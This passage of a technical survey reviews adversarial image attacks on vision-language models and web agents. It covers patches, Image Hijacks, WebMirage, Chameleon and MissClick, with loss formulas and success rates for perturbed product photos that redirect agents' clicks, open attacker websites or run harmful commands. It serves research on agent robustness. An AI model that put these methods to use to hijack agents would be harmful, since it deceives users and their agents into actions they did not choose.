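Other researchers tried to use the fragility of perturbations as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299 by 299 pixel image by a random amount of up to 31 pixels. They then placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331 pixels, which gave 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

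A strong iterative attack reduced the accuracy of the classifier Inception-v3 to 0%, and the random step restored it to 96.9%. In a separate test, enlarging the images from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8%. Simpler attacks that take a single gradient step remained more effective. When one such attack changed pixel values by up to 10 levels, accuracy was still only 51.0% after the same enlargement.

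In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) cut 30 random squares from each image, each covering about 16% of its area. They enlarged the squares to full size and averaged the classifier's predictions. The classifier, which is 76% accurate on clean images, then labelled 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly. They inferred that perturbations are sensitive to changes in location and scale. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images, to 65.4% for a classifier trained and tested with such crops.

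Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence. They computed perturbations against 21 fixed combinations of size and position. The iterative attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 62.9%, and the strongest single-step attack reduced it to 32.8%. They wrote that attacking all 12,528 combinations was computationally impossible.

Attackers did not need to target each of them separately. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used expectation over transformation with the defence's own random steps as T. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with changes of at most about 8/255. The classifier also gave the attacker's chosen label for every image, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten random draws. The same approach defeated Guo and colleagues' cropping.

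The explanation is overfitting. A perturbation optimised against 21 fixed combinations can exploit details of those 21 and fail on the other 12,507. Drawing new random combinations in every round leaves no fixed set to exploit, and a modest sample is enough because neighbouring sizes and positions have much in common. The one-pixel result therefore reflected how narrowly the attacker had optimised. It is still relevant to the seller because a perturbation computed on the photo alone is optimised just as narrowly.

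The episode also changed how researchers judge defences. The 2018 paper lists five signs that a defence only hides useful gradients from the attacker. One sign is that single-step attacks beat iterative ones, as happened in the test with 21 combinations. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a randomised defence can show none of these signs and still be vulnerable.

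### A patch for any scene

A printed turtle carries its perturbation over its whole surface. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead made a separate sticker that works when someone places it beside other objects. They averaged over scenes as well as transformations:

maximise E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log P(z | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies the transformation t, such as a rotation or resizing, to the patch p and pastes the result into the scene x at location l. Because x, t and l all vary, the patch cannot depend on one background, size or position.

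In a demonstration of a printed patch, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photo of a table with a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put the patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tested patches of different sizes, placing each size at random positions on 400 ImageNet images, and found that success depended on the share of the image the patch covered. The patch also worked in a phone app whose classifier they had not used to optimise it, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

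Of the vision experiments from this period, the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues comes closest to an embedded image, but the patch is plainly visible and its pixels could take any value. They also describe a version that must stay within ε of a chosen starting picture, and they show that disguised patches keep much of their effectiveness. A disguised patch, such as a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, is still visible, but its purpose is hidden.

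Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the classifier must give each photo a single label. A photo may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the classifier learns to pick the most conspicuous object. The patch is more conspicuous to the model than any real object. They expected a detector, which labels each region separately, to label the patch as a toaster and the rest of the scene as usual.

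A screenshot agent resembles both a classifier and a detector. Like a classifier, it produces one output for the whole picture, so a conspicuous image could dominate its choice of action. But its options are spread across the page, like a detector's regions, and it has to compare them with each other.

### Fixed and moving patches on a vision-language model

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to a model that generates text in *Image Hijacks*. They attacked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, to make it output a fixed sentence that would send the user to the attacker's website. They counted an attempt as successful only if the output matched that sentence exactly, and they tested each image with 1,000 user instructions not used in the optimisation.

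When the attacker controlled the whole image, the success rate was 0% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 94% with 4/255 and 99% with 16/255. The researchers then limited the attacker to a square patch, either fixed or moving, with no limit on its pixel values. The fixed patch represents one attacker-controlled image on a web page that an assistant reads as a screenshot. The moving patch represents an attacker who does not know where that image will appear, so the patch's position was random in both optimisation and testing.

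| Patch width | Share of the image | Fixed position | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 3% | 0% | not tested |
| 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | not tested |
| 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | not tested |
| 100 pixels | 20% | 100% | not tested |
| 120 pixels | 29% | not tested | 0% |
| 160 pixels | 51% | not tested | 98% |
| 200 pixels | 80% | not tested | 99% |

The smallest moving patch that worked had about seven times the area of the smallest fixed patch that worked. This is the clearest early measurement of how much an unknown position hinders an attacker. Smaller patches might work with a longer run or a better method, because the researchers stopped each optimisation after at most 12 hours on one graphics processor. Still, the seller's thumbnail fills only about 0.8% of the screenshot, and in these experiments a fixed patch covering 3% of the image failed even with unlimited pixel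 changes.

The moving patches also looked different, with readable text and recognisable objects emerging in them. They kept working after heavy random noise or strong JPEG compression. Bailey and colleagues suggest that these large features may make the attack work. If so, optimising for many positions tends to produce patterns that people notice, which is a problem for an attacker who needs the photo to look normal.

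These results did not carry over to other models. Images optimised on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another vision-language model, and images optimised on BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA. One image optimised on both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

### What a web page changes besides geometry

Most of these experiments varied the size, position, angle or lighting of an image and kept the target the same. "Rifle" is the right answer for the attacker from every side of the turtle, but the label of the seller's product changes from page to page. For an attack on clicks, the target therefore has to vary with the page s:

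maximise E_{s∼S} [ log P(z_s | s(x + δ)) ]

Here S is a range of pages, s(x + δ) is the screenshot of page s with the altered photo in it, and z_s is the click that selects the seller's product on that page. Several later attacks on web agents also optimise over many pages. The gradients for different pages may conflict, because a change that makes "21" more likely on one page can make "4" less likely on another.

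In one *Image Hijacks* task, the model had to copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker, so the correct output varied. This was harder than producing a fixed sentence. A stationary 60-pixel patch succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 95% for the fixed sentence, and a moving patch that covered 80% of the image reached only 36%. The varying part came from the user's text, whereas a screenshot agent would have to find it elsewhere on the page.

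None of the early experiments tested rival products. Brown and colleagues put their patch, designed to make a classifier output "toaster", into scenes with other objects, such as a banana. But none of these objects was a competing toaster, and the classifier received no user request or product title that could have favored one of them.

A near miss can also be more useful to an attacker against an image classifier than against a screenshot agent. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, the next most common labels were "revolver" and "holster", either of which would satisfy an attacker who only wants to hide the turtle. But if a screenshot agent outputs 20 instead of the attacker's target, 21, it clicks on a competitor's product.

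## Controlled experiments on image size, text, position and surrounding content

Many things change at once on a real results page, so it is hard to tell why a perturbation fails. Since 2024, three research groups have placed perturbed images in screenshots and varied only one or two conditions at a time, such as image size or the products beside the image. None fully separates the causes, because changing one part of a screenshot usually changes something else in the model's input.

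### Size and text

Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) ran the simplest of these experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, the first version of their ICLR paper. They placed a perturbed image, followed by three unaltered images of other items, on a blank background. They had computed the perturbation on CLIP models to make the first image match a false caption, such as one describing a black phone as white. They then gave a model the false caption and asked it to select the first image that matched. The attack succeeded if the model chose the perturbed image.

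The tests used two image sizes and two screenshot sizes. In half of them, the model also received text that surrounded each original image on its web page. The footprints in the table are based on the assumption that the images and screenshots were square.

| Image width / screenshot width (pixels) | Footprint | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
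| 256 / 2048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 6.3% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

The success rate rises steadily with the footprint when there is no text, but not when there is text. With text, the 256-pixel image in the large screenshot had a success rate of 33%, compared with 22% for the 128-pixel image in the small one. The 256-pixel image's footprint was only a quarter as large, so relative size doesn't fully explain the success rate.

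Text roughly halved the smaller image's success rate in both screenshots, but lowered the larger image's rate by only 7 and 17 percentage points. This may be because the text takes up the same number of tokens whatever the screenshot's size. If the image competes with the text, its number of visual tokens may matter more than the share of the screenshot it fills. This explanation depends on how the model resizes its input. It fails for a model that shrinks a 2048-pixel screenshot to 768 pixels, because the 256-pixel image is then only 96 pixels wide.

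Some of the difference may also be due to chance. All eight percentages are consistent, after rounding, with 55 trials per cell. With that many trials, the 11-point gap between 33% and 22% would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it is not strong evidence of a real difference.

A model that picked one of the four images at random would choose the perturbed one 25% of the time. The table has no figures for unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the 29% in the first row is due to the perturbation. Two of the rates with text are below 25%, which suggests that the model used the text to rule out the perturbed image.

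Because the background was blank and the images were in a fixed order, the test isolates the effects of size and text from those of layout and position. But a perturbation could also fail because it did not transfer from the CLIP models to the tested model. When GPT-4V received perturbed images alone, 58% of its captions matched the false caption (71% for visible features such as colour), so many perturbations failed even without surrounding content.

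Rescaling is another confound, because Wu and colleagues computed the perturbations at 180 pixels, so the 128-pixel image is shrunk and the 256-pixel image is enlarged. However, the resolution at which GPT-4V received single images made little difference, which is evidence against rescaling being the only cause.

The paper does not name the model used for the four-image task. Its agents ran on GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results are for models more than two years old.

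Han and colleagues measured the effect of size for an attacker who knows the size in advance. Their method, WebMirage, published in October 2026, optimises a perturbation over many versions of a page to make the browser click on the attacker's product. For the size test, they built pages with four images of equal size, labelled A to D, and perturbed one by up to 16/255. They varied the image size and kept the request, the candidates and all other text the same. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the browser clicked on the perturbed product.

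| Footprint | Average | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | MiniCPM-o | Phi-3-Vision | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.8 | 61.9 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| 5% | 85.3 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 85.9 | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| 10% | 97.4 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |

The average failure rate falls from 37.2% to 2.6%, and all five models show the same trend. The paper is recent, but the five models are open models from 2023 to early 2025, with 4 to 34 billion parameters.

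Han and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each of the three footprints in the table, so the figures measure how well an attacker can do at a known size. They do not measure transfer between sizes. If a seller optimises a perturbation for a footprint of 10% and the shop then shows the photo at 2%, the success rate could be far below 62.8%.

The three rival images grew along with the perturbed one, and together the four covered 8% of the screenshot in the first condition and 40% in the last. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of the perturbed image's size. If larger rival images make the attack harder, the results understate how much enlarging only the perturbed image would help.

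The thumbnail in the seller's example has a footprint of about 0.8%, which is smaller than any in this test. Reducing the footprint from 5% to 2% lowered the attack's success rate by 22.5 percentage points. If another reduction by the same factor lowered it by the same amount, the success rate at 0.8% would be about 40%, but this is only an extrapolation.

Results from public websites also suggest that image size matters. WebMirage did worst on a home-services site, where Han and colleagues note that thumbnails are often smaller and layouts denser. Thumbnail size may not be the only reason, because requests on that site also depend more on facts that a photo doesn't show, such as a babysitter's experience.

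### Alone or in a screenshot

The four-image task covers only a small part of what an agent does. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues gave complete web agents 200 tasks on test versions of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. Each task had a user's goal and a conflicting attacker's goal. About 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

Wu and colleagues compared two agents based on GPT-4o. In the first, GPT-4o captioned each image separately, then received the captions with the screenshot. The second received only the screenshot. The attack through CLIP models succeeded in 19% of trials against the first agent and 10% against the second. The success rate was 31% against a third agent, which used a separate captioner whose parameters the attacker had.

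The comparison between 19% and 10% is more informative about the effect of the screenshot because the attack and the underlying model were the same. The gap between 31% and 10% does not measure that effect, because the attack on the captioner was white-box and did not have to work inside a screenshot.

The first version of the paper gives separate figures for goals that require the agent to get a fact about an item wrong, such as its colour or price. It also gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack.

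| Model | Attack success, with own captions | Attack success, screenshot only | Ordinary success, with own captions | Ordinary success, screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 43% | 21% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 12% | 64% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26% | 18% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 18% | 74% | 73% |

These rates for GPT-4o are higher than the later rates of 19% and 10%, probably because the later rates include a second kind of goal, in which the agent has to do something unrelated to the user's request. All three later rates would follow if about 55% of the tasks had the first kind of goal and the CLIP attack never succeeded at the second kind.

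Without captions, the attack succeeded less often on every model, but agents built on three of the models also completed fewer ordinary tasks. GPT-4V's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 17 percentage points, and an agent that has trouble using the images on a page is also harder to mislead with one of them. This confound is much smaller for GPT-4o, whose ordinary success rate fell by only one point while the attack's success rate fell by nearly half.

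Even for GPT-4o, the comparison changes more than the size and surroundings of the image. An agent with captions receives the attacker's false description as text, and models can rely more on text than on the image. Wu and colleagues found an example when they attacked the separate captioner. GPT-4V accurately described 95% of the same perturbed images and never produced the attacker's caption, but an agent based on GPT-4V usually followed that caption when the captioner supplied it.

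A false caption may therefore influence the agent more than an equally false impression from the screenshot. Part of the drop from 19% to 10% could come from losing the caption, even if the perturbation affected the model's perception equally in both cases. The agent also draws frames and numbers on the screenshot, which aren't there when the model captions an image by itself.

### New surroundings for an unchanged patch

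Aichberger and colleagues kept the perturbed pixels the same and changed the rest of the screen. They optimised four patches, each for one request and one screenshot. Two were in the centre of a desktop wallpaper and two were images in a social media post. In each setting, one patch had a 33-token target output that would make the computer run out of memory, and the other had a 52-token one that would open a particular website. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched the target exactly.

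Each cell in the table gives the success rate when the model always chose its most probable token, followed by the rate when it sampled tokens from its full probability distribution.

| Setting and target | Original request and screenshot | Twelve other requests | Twelve other screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Desktop, website | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
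| Social media, memory | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Social media, website | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the desktop, only the icons moved, and they never covered the patch. The same perturbed pixels therefore reached the model at the same size and in the same position on the token grid, so resizing, cropping and misalignment cannot explain why the perturbation failed. This is the clearest evidence that changes elsewhere on the screen can stop a perturbation from working.

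The patches failed even though they were large for a web page. The desktop patch covered 14% of the screenshot and the social media image about 12%, compared with 0.8% for the seller's thumbnail. Allowing larger pixel changes did not help either. The desktop patches faded towards their corners, which reduced the average limit on pixel changes to about 3/255, but the social media patches could use 25/255 throughout and failed just as completely.

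However, the new screenshots also changed the model's text input. The agent used a screen parser, a program that finds the buttons, text and images on the screen. It draws numbered boxes around many of them and writes a list of the elements with their descriptions and positions. Moving an icon also moved its box and changed the position in its list entry. The list had 18 elements for the original desktop screenshot and 62 for the social media one. The changed picture, the changed text or both could have caused the failure.

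The tests with other requests are a partial control because they changed the text but not the screenshot. The patches still worked in at least 31% of those trials, so changing the text does not always disable them. But a new request replaces only a sentence or two, while a new social media feed can change dozens of list entries. Pairing each new screenshot with the old text would separate the effect of the image from the effect of the text.

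Wu and colleagues also found that attacks often still work when the agent has a different goal on the same page. They retested attacks that had already succeeded, and the CLIP attack succeeded again in 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Aichberger and colleagues, because they exclude attacks that failed the first time.

The patches could have made most of the target tokens more likely on the new screens even though the success rate was 0.00. When the model always chooses its most probable token, the attack fails if even one of the 33 or 52 target tokens is not the most probable.

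The test also used few screenshots. If the trials are independent, a patch that failed on all twelve screenshots could still have a true success rate as high as about 22%. All four patches failed on all their new screenshots, which lowers that limit to about 6% if they share the same true rate.

The stopping rule may have contributed to this result. The optimisation ended once every target token passed the 99% threshold on the original screenshot, so nothing in the process favoured a patch that would also work on other screens. The result describes patches optimised for one screen on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and does not establish a limit on what a patch of that size can do.

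Han and colleagues found a similar drop with a different attack. They adapted Wu and colleagues' method so that a model's written reasoning would name the attacker's product as the best match, and they optimised each perturbation on a single screenshot. Across five models and four kinds of website, the attack succeeded 8.0% to 19.7% of the time on the pages used for optimisation. When the product's position or the competing products changed, the rate fell to between 0% and 5.5%, and it was zero in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and website type.

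This is weaker evidence than the desktop test, because the attack rarely worked even on the original pages. The product's candidate label could also change with its position, so some perturbations may still have influenced the model without making it click the right product. But these were real shopping and booking pages, where the perturbed image was one of several similar products or profiles.

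### Rival images and position

Han and colleagues also tested rival images and position separately, using perturbations from WebMirage. They selected 420 shopping tasks in which exactly four products, including the attacker's, fitted the user's request. They then replaced rival images with ones not used in the optimisation, moved the attacker's image to other product positions, or did both. The success rates are averages over the five models in the size test.

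| Change to the page | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One unseen rival image, position fixed | 97.4% |
| Three unseen rival images, position fixed | 91.4% |
| No position shift, rivals fixed | 96.8% |
| Three position shifts, rivals fixed | 85.6% |
| Three position shifts, with unseen rivals | 80.0% |

The attack scored 6 points lower when all three rivals were replaced than when only one was, and position shifts lowered its score by 11.2 points. These losses are small compared with the complete failure of the patches that Aichberger and colleagues optimised for one screenshot. This is probably mainly because WebMirage optimises each perturbation over many combinations of rivals and positions. Its target is also much shorter, because it includes only the few tokens that determine the click. The table therefore covers only perturbations prepared for pages that change, and a perturbation made for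 a single image could lose far more.

The test that varied the competing images isolates its variable best, because it kept the number of products, their sizes and the position of the attacker's image the same. But it covers only one kind of surrounding content, since it did not vary the banners, menus or overall layout.

Moving the image changes how it falls on the token grid and what is next to it, and may also give it a new candidate label. Any of these changes could have caused the drop from 96.8% to 85.6%.

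With the new labels, the success rate was still 85.6%, far above the 25% expected if the model always gave the same label. This means that the model usually selected the perturbed image and gave the label for its new position.

If the drops in success rate from position shifts and unseen rivals added up, the rate with three position shifts and three unseen rivals would be about 80%. The published 80.0% is an average over different numbers of unseen rivals, so the rate for the hardest combination is probably lower.

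The choice of tasks affects these rates. Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, completed the task and chose a product other than the attacker's target. The target's baseline selection rate was therefore zero. But all four products fitted the request, so the perturbation only had to change the agent's choice among acceptable products.

In a separate measurement with four agent set-ups, the agent chose the perturbed item in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases when the item was visible but irrelevant to the request. Han and colleagues consider a low rate desirable because an agent that keeps choosing irrelevant products would attract attention, but it seriously limits a seller who wants the agent to pick the product whatever the shopper asked for.

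## Experiments that optimise a perturbation over many pages

An attacker who expects the page to change can look for the perturbation with the lowest average loss over a range of pages S. The loss L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the output that the attacker wants on a given page, so it falls as this output becomes more likely. The attacker can't average over every possible page, so each optimisation step places the altered photo in one page or a small batch of pages from S and estimates the average from those. This is expectation over transformation with web pages in place of rotations and changes of scale.

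The result depends heavily on which pages are in S. If they all show the photo in the same place, the perturbation may not work when the photo appears elsewhere on the page. Some published attacks change only the positions of a few icons around a fixed patch. Others move the photo, replace the items competing with it and change the target output to match.

### Twelve requests and twelve screens

The patches that Aichberger and colleagues optimised for one screenshot failed on every new screenshot. The researchers then made four new patches, each optimised over all 144 pairings of 12 requests with 12 screenshots. Each optimisation step used eight random pairs, and a run ended only when every token of the target had a probability above 99% for all eight. The size of the patch (about a seventh of the screen), the perturbation budget and the target texts stayed the same.

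Two components of the agent, the resizing step and the screen parser, do not supply gradients. The researchers replaced the resizing step with an approximation that does. They could not do the same for the parser, so they ran it on the clean screenshots, treated its numbered boxes and list of elements as fixed, and placed the patch where no box crossed it. They checked at intervals whether the perturbation had made the parser draw a box inside the patch, and it never had.

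They tested the patches on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. Each cell in the table gives the success rate without random sampling, then the rate with it.

| Setting and target | Same parser | Unseen parser |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.36 |
| Desktop, website | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
| Social media, memory | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.29 |
| Social media, website | 1.00 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.71 |

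With the same parser and no random sampling, success on unseen screenshots rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The earlier failure was therefore due to the narrow optimisation, not a limit on what a patch of that size can do. With only twelve screens in the sample, a patch that works on all of them could still have a true success rate as low as about 78% on such screens.

The improvement required much more computation. The number of steps rose from about 600 to 20,000 on the desktop and from 3,000 to 28,000 on social media. Each step also used eight pairs instead of one, so the model had to process roughly 270 times as many screenshots for the desktop and 75 times as many for social media.

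The right-hand column gives the success rates when the researchers replaced the agent's parser with one not used in the optimisation. The new parser finds different elements and describes them in different words, so it changes both the boxes on the screenshot and the accompanying text. On the screens and requests used in the optimisation, changing the parser alone lowered the success rate to between 0.69 and 1.00, so an attacker has to plan for the agent's own software as well as the website. With new screens and requests as well, the rate fell to between 0.40 and 0.98.

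In these tests, the agent encountered the patch at its first step. Aichberger and colleagues also tried a longer task, in which the agent started from an empty desktop and had to summarise the latest posts on a social network. It usually reached the site within ten steps, though at the highest level of randomness four of five runs never reached it. The researchers then inserted the patch into each of the 24 social media screenshots. Without random sampling, the patch with the memory target succeeded on every screenshot used in the optimisation and on 67% of the unseen ones. The patch with the website target succeeded on 61% and 42%, respectively.

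The patches had almost always worked on these same screens at the first step. The request was new, but new requests had made little difference before. The most likely cause of the drop is the record of earlier actions, which the agent adds to the model's input as it works.

Conditions were easier for these patches than they would be for the seller's photo. They never moved, and each covered about 17 times as much of the screen as the seller's thumbnail. The target text was also the same on every screen.

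### Generated pages

Zhang and colleagues used a much wider range of pages for Chameleon. For each of six websites, they had GPT-4o turn a real page into a template that kept the site's layout and styling but left gaps for products or posts. They checked how the template looked in a browser and had the model correct it over several rounds. They collected an average of more than 5,000 items per site to fill the gaps, and varied the position of the perturbed photo among the items. A second model wrote a user request for each page.

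They also added zero to ten randomly chosen earlier actions to the model's input, so the optimisation covered the kind of history text that probably weakened Aichberger and colleagues' patches. Every step used a newly generated page.

Chameleon's loss has two parts:

L_total = −log P(z | s(x + δ)) + 0.3 · (A_out / A_in)

Here s(x + δ) is the screenshot with the altered photo in it, and z is the attacker's target. A_in and A_out are the average attention weights of visual tokens inside and outside the photo, respectively. Both come from the model's last layer and are averaged over all attention heads and generated tokens. The first part makes the attacker's target more likely, and the second draws attention towards the photo.

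The seller's thumbnail takes up 25 of the screenshot's 2,993 visual tokens. If all visual tokens receive equal attention, A_out/A_in is 1 and the second part adds 0.3 to the loss. If each thumbnail token receives ten times as much attention as each other token, this part adds only 0.03, although the thumbnail gets just 7.8% of the attention. Raising that share to 50% would lower the loss by less than 0.03 more. The attention loss therefore has most effect when the model would otherwise give the photo almost no attention, and does little to make the photo dominate the screenshot.

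The researchers tested each perturbation on 1,200 new pages per site. The average success rate over the six sites was 16.6% for Qwen2-VL, 50.1% for LLaVA-1.5, 26.2% for UI-TARS and 32.6% for OS-Atlas. The last two are versions of Qwen2-VL trained further to operate screens. Rates for individual pairs of model and site ranged from 8.1% to 76.6%. Perturbations optimised on the photo alone averaged only 3.9% to 6.4% in the same test.

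These rates may be somewhat low, because an attempt succeeded only if the model's output matched the target command exactly. An extra space or a "www" in the address counted as a failure, even if the browser would have opened the same page.

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time on two models. The table gives average success rates over the six sites, in per cent.

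| Version | OS-Atlas | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32.6 | 50.1 |
| 100 collected screenshots instead of generated pages | 16.7 | 34.0 |
| No attention loss | 28.0 | 42.6 |

Replacing the generated pages with 100 collected screenshots weakened the attack by about 16 percentage points on both models, while removing the attention loss weakened it by 4.6 and 7.5 points. Aichberger and colleagues used only twelve screenshots, so the result suggests that a photo that moves among changing products needs many more examples than a patch that stays in place.

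The comparison probably overstates the value of having more pages, though, because the test pages came from the same generator as the pages in the full method. Perturbations optimised on collected screenshots were therefore tested on pages that may have looked slightly different from their own. A test on live pages would have been fairer.

The attention loss also helped more on some sites than on others. On LLaVA-1.5, removing it lowered the score by 11.3 points on QQ Music, where the full method did worst, and by 3.6 points on NetEase Cloud Music, where the full method did best. This fits the idea that the attention loss mainly helps when the model would otherwise ignore the photo, but the pattern is much weaker on OS-Atlas.

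Zhang and colleagues also ran a complete agent on a copy of the NetEase site and asked it to open the first recommended playlist. The agent did so when the page contained the original image, but went to the attacker's page when the page contained the perturbed one. This demonstration used only one task, so it gives no success rate, but it shows that the attack can work on an agent controlling a real browser.

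Chameleon targets the same command on every page, which is to open a fixed web address, but a seller who wants a click on a product needs a target that changes from page to page.

### Targets that change with the page

WebMirage, the method of Han and colleagues, changes the target along with the page. It starts by finding the interchangeable positions on a page, such as the product positions on a shop's results page. Each optimisation step then has four parts:

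1. Choose one of these positions at random for the attacker's photo.
2. Fill the others with rival images from a large pool, such as photos of similar products.
3. Rebuild the list of page elements, with the candidate labels that the agent would give them on this page.
4. Compute the loss for the response that selects the attacker's product by its current label.

In symbols, the objective is

minimise E_{k,r} [ L(I(x + δ, k, r), q_k, z_k) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

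where k is the position of the photo, r is the set of rival images and I is the resulting screenshot. The text input q_k contains the rebuilt list, and z_k is the response with the right label for position k.

Averaging over pages favours perturbations that make the model choose the photo, rather than ones that only make one label more likely, because each label is right on only some pages.

Han and colleagues also changed what the loss measures. They automatically analysed the software that extracts the command from the model's response, tracing which parts of the response reach the browser. They then restricted the loss to the tokens in those parts:

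L_action = −(1/K) Σ_i log P(z^{a_i} | z^{<a_i}, I, q)

The K numbers a_i are the positions of the tokens that determine the action, and z^{<a_i} is all the target text before position a_i.

The table compares the two losses on four agents. SeeAct and WebVoyager ran on public websites. The other two ran on a shop in VisualWebArena, a collection of imitation websites for testing agents. One received the page elements as a text list and the other as numbered marks on the screenshot.

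| Agent | Success, full response | Success, action tokens only | Target length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 74.5% | 90.0% | 59 → 16 |
| WebVoyager | 63.5% | 85.4% | 65 → 6 |
| VisualWebArena, text list | 70.8% | 96.2% | 125 → 8 |
| VisualWebArena, numbered marks | 72.6% | 95.8% | 103 → 8 |
| Average | 70.4% | 91.9% | 88 → 9.5 |

With the shorter target, the optimisation converged after an average of 441 passes over the training data. With the full response, it had not converged on any of the four agents when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 passes. With more computation, the attacker might therefore close part of the gap between 70.4% and 91.9%.

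A possible weakness of the restricted loss is that, during optimisation, the model is given the attacker's reference text up to the label and only has to predict the label. In a real run, the model writes its own reasoning first, and that reasoning could favour another product. The high success rates show that this rarely protected these agents, but a model that compares products at length before choosing might resist the attack more often.

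SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so they provide better evidence on embedded images than the two VisualWebArena agents, which also received a caption for each image.

The average of 91.9% comes from pages with the same photo position and rival images as in the optimisation, but with new user requests and earlier actions. Han and colleagues used SeeAct to separately test unseen pages, where the photo moved to another product position or the rival images changed. The figures below are percentages averaged over five models.

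| Type of website | Seen pages | Unseen pages |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| Accommodation | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Tutoring | 91.2 | 87.6 |
| Home services | 74.0 | 67.8 |

The drop is less than 4 percentage points for each of the first three types of site and about 6 points for home services. Among single models, the rate on unseen pages ranged from 60.9% for LLaVA-1.6 on home services to 95.1% for Qwen2-VL on retail sites. These are the best results for a photo that moves among real products. But some of the unseen pages differed from the seen pages in only one way. When Han and colleagues changed both the position and the rivals in their controlled test, the rate was 80.0%.

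Rewording the requests lowered the average success rate across several sites and agents only slightly, from 94.1% to 89.8%. The perturbation budget had a larger effect. On retail tasks, the attack succeeded 73.2% of the time with a budget of 8/255, 93.8% with 16/255 and 98.9% with 32/255.

Most agents that clicked on the attacker's product also bought or booked it. With SeeAct, 90.0% of attacks produced the click and 86.9% produced the final purchase, booking or choice of provider. Of the 265 runs that failed after the click, about 43% stopped at a login page, 32% at a pop-up and 15% at a page that would not load. The agent moved away from the attacker's product in only 9%. The attack would therefore succeed more often against a shopper whose agent is already logged in.

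### Agents that click by coordinates

Han and colleagues leave out agents whose models return a click as pixel coordinates. For those agents, the correct output also changes when the photo moves.

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) studies how to attack coordinates when the page does not change. The two models it attacks, OS-Atlas and UGround, find the place on a screenshot that matches an instruction and write its coordinates one digit at a time. Ran and Zhao scaled the coordinates from 0 to 1,000, so an error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by a tenth of the screen's width or height, while the same error in the last digit moves it by a thousandth. They therefore weighted the hundreds digit 100 times as heavily as the last digit in the loss, and the tens digit 10 times as heavily.

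The table shows how often four different losses moved the click onto an element chosen by the attacker, in per cent.

| What the loss measures | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the coordinate text, equally | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Distance between the average predicted click and the target | 15.7 | 27.6 |
| The target digits, equally | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| The target digits, weighted by place value | 44.9 | 62.7 |

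The second loss has a flaw, because the average of the digits, weighted by probability, can equal the target even when the model will write a different digit. If the target is 5 and the model gives 1 a probability of 48%, 8 a probability of 16% and 9 a probability of 36%, the average is exactly 5, but the model will write 1. As with WebMirage, the attack improved when the loss concentrated on the tokens that decide the action.

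MissClick optimises a separate perturbation for each screenshot and applies it to the whole screenshot, so it doesn't show what perturbing a single photo could do. It does show why coordinates are a difficult target for the seller. If the thumbnail is near coordinate 212 on one page and 748 on the next, the same perturbation has to make the model more likely to output a 2 on the first page and a 7 on the second.

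Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoid this problem by not using a target click at all. Their attack, PRAC, perturbs one product photo and maximises the share of visual attention that it receives:

maximise E_{k,r} [ average over t and h of log(a_{t,h}(photo) / a_{t,h}(screenshot)) ]

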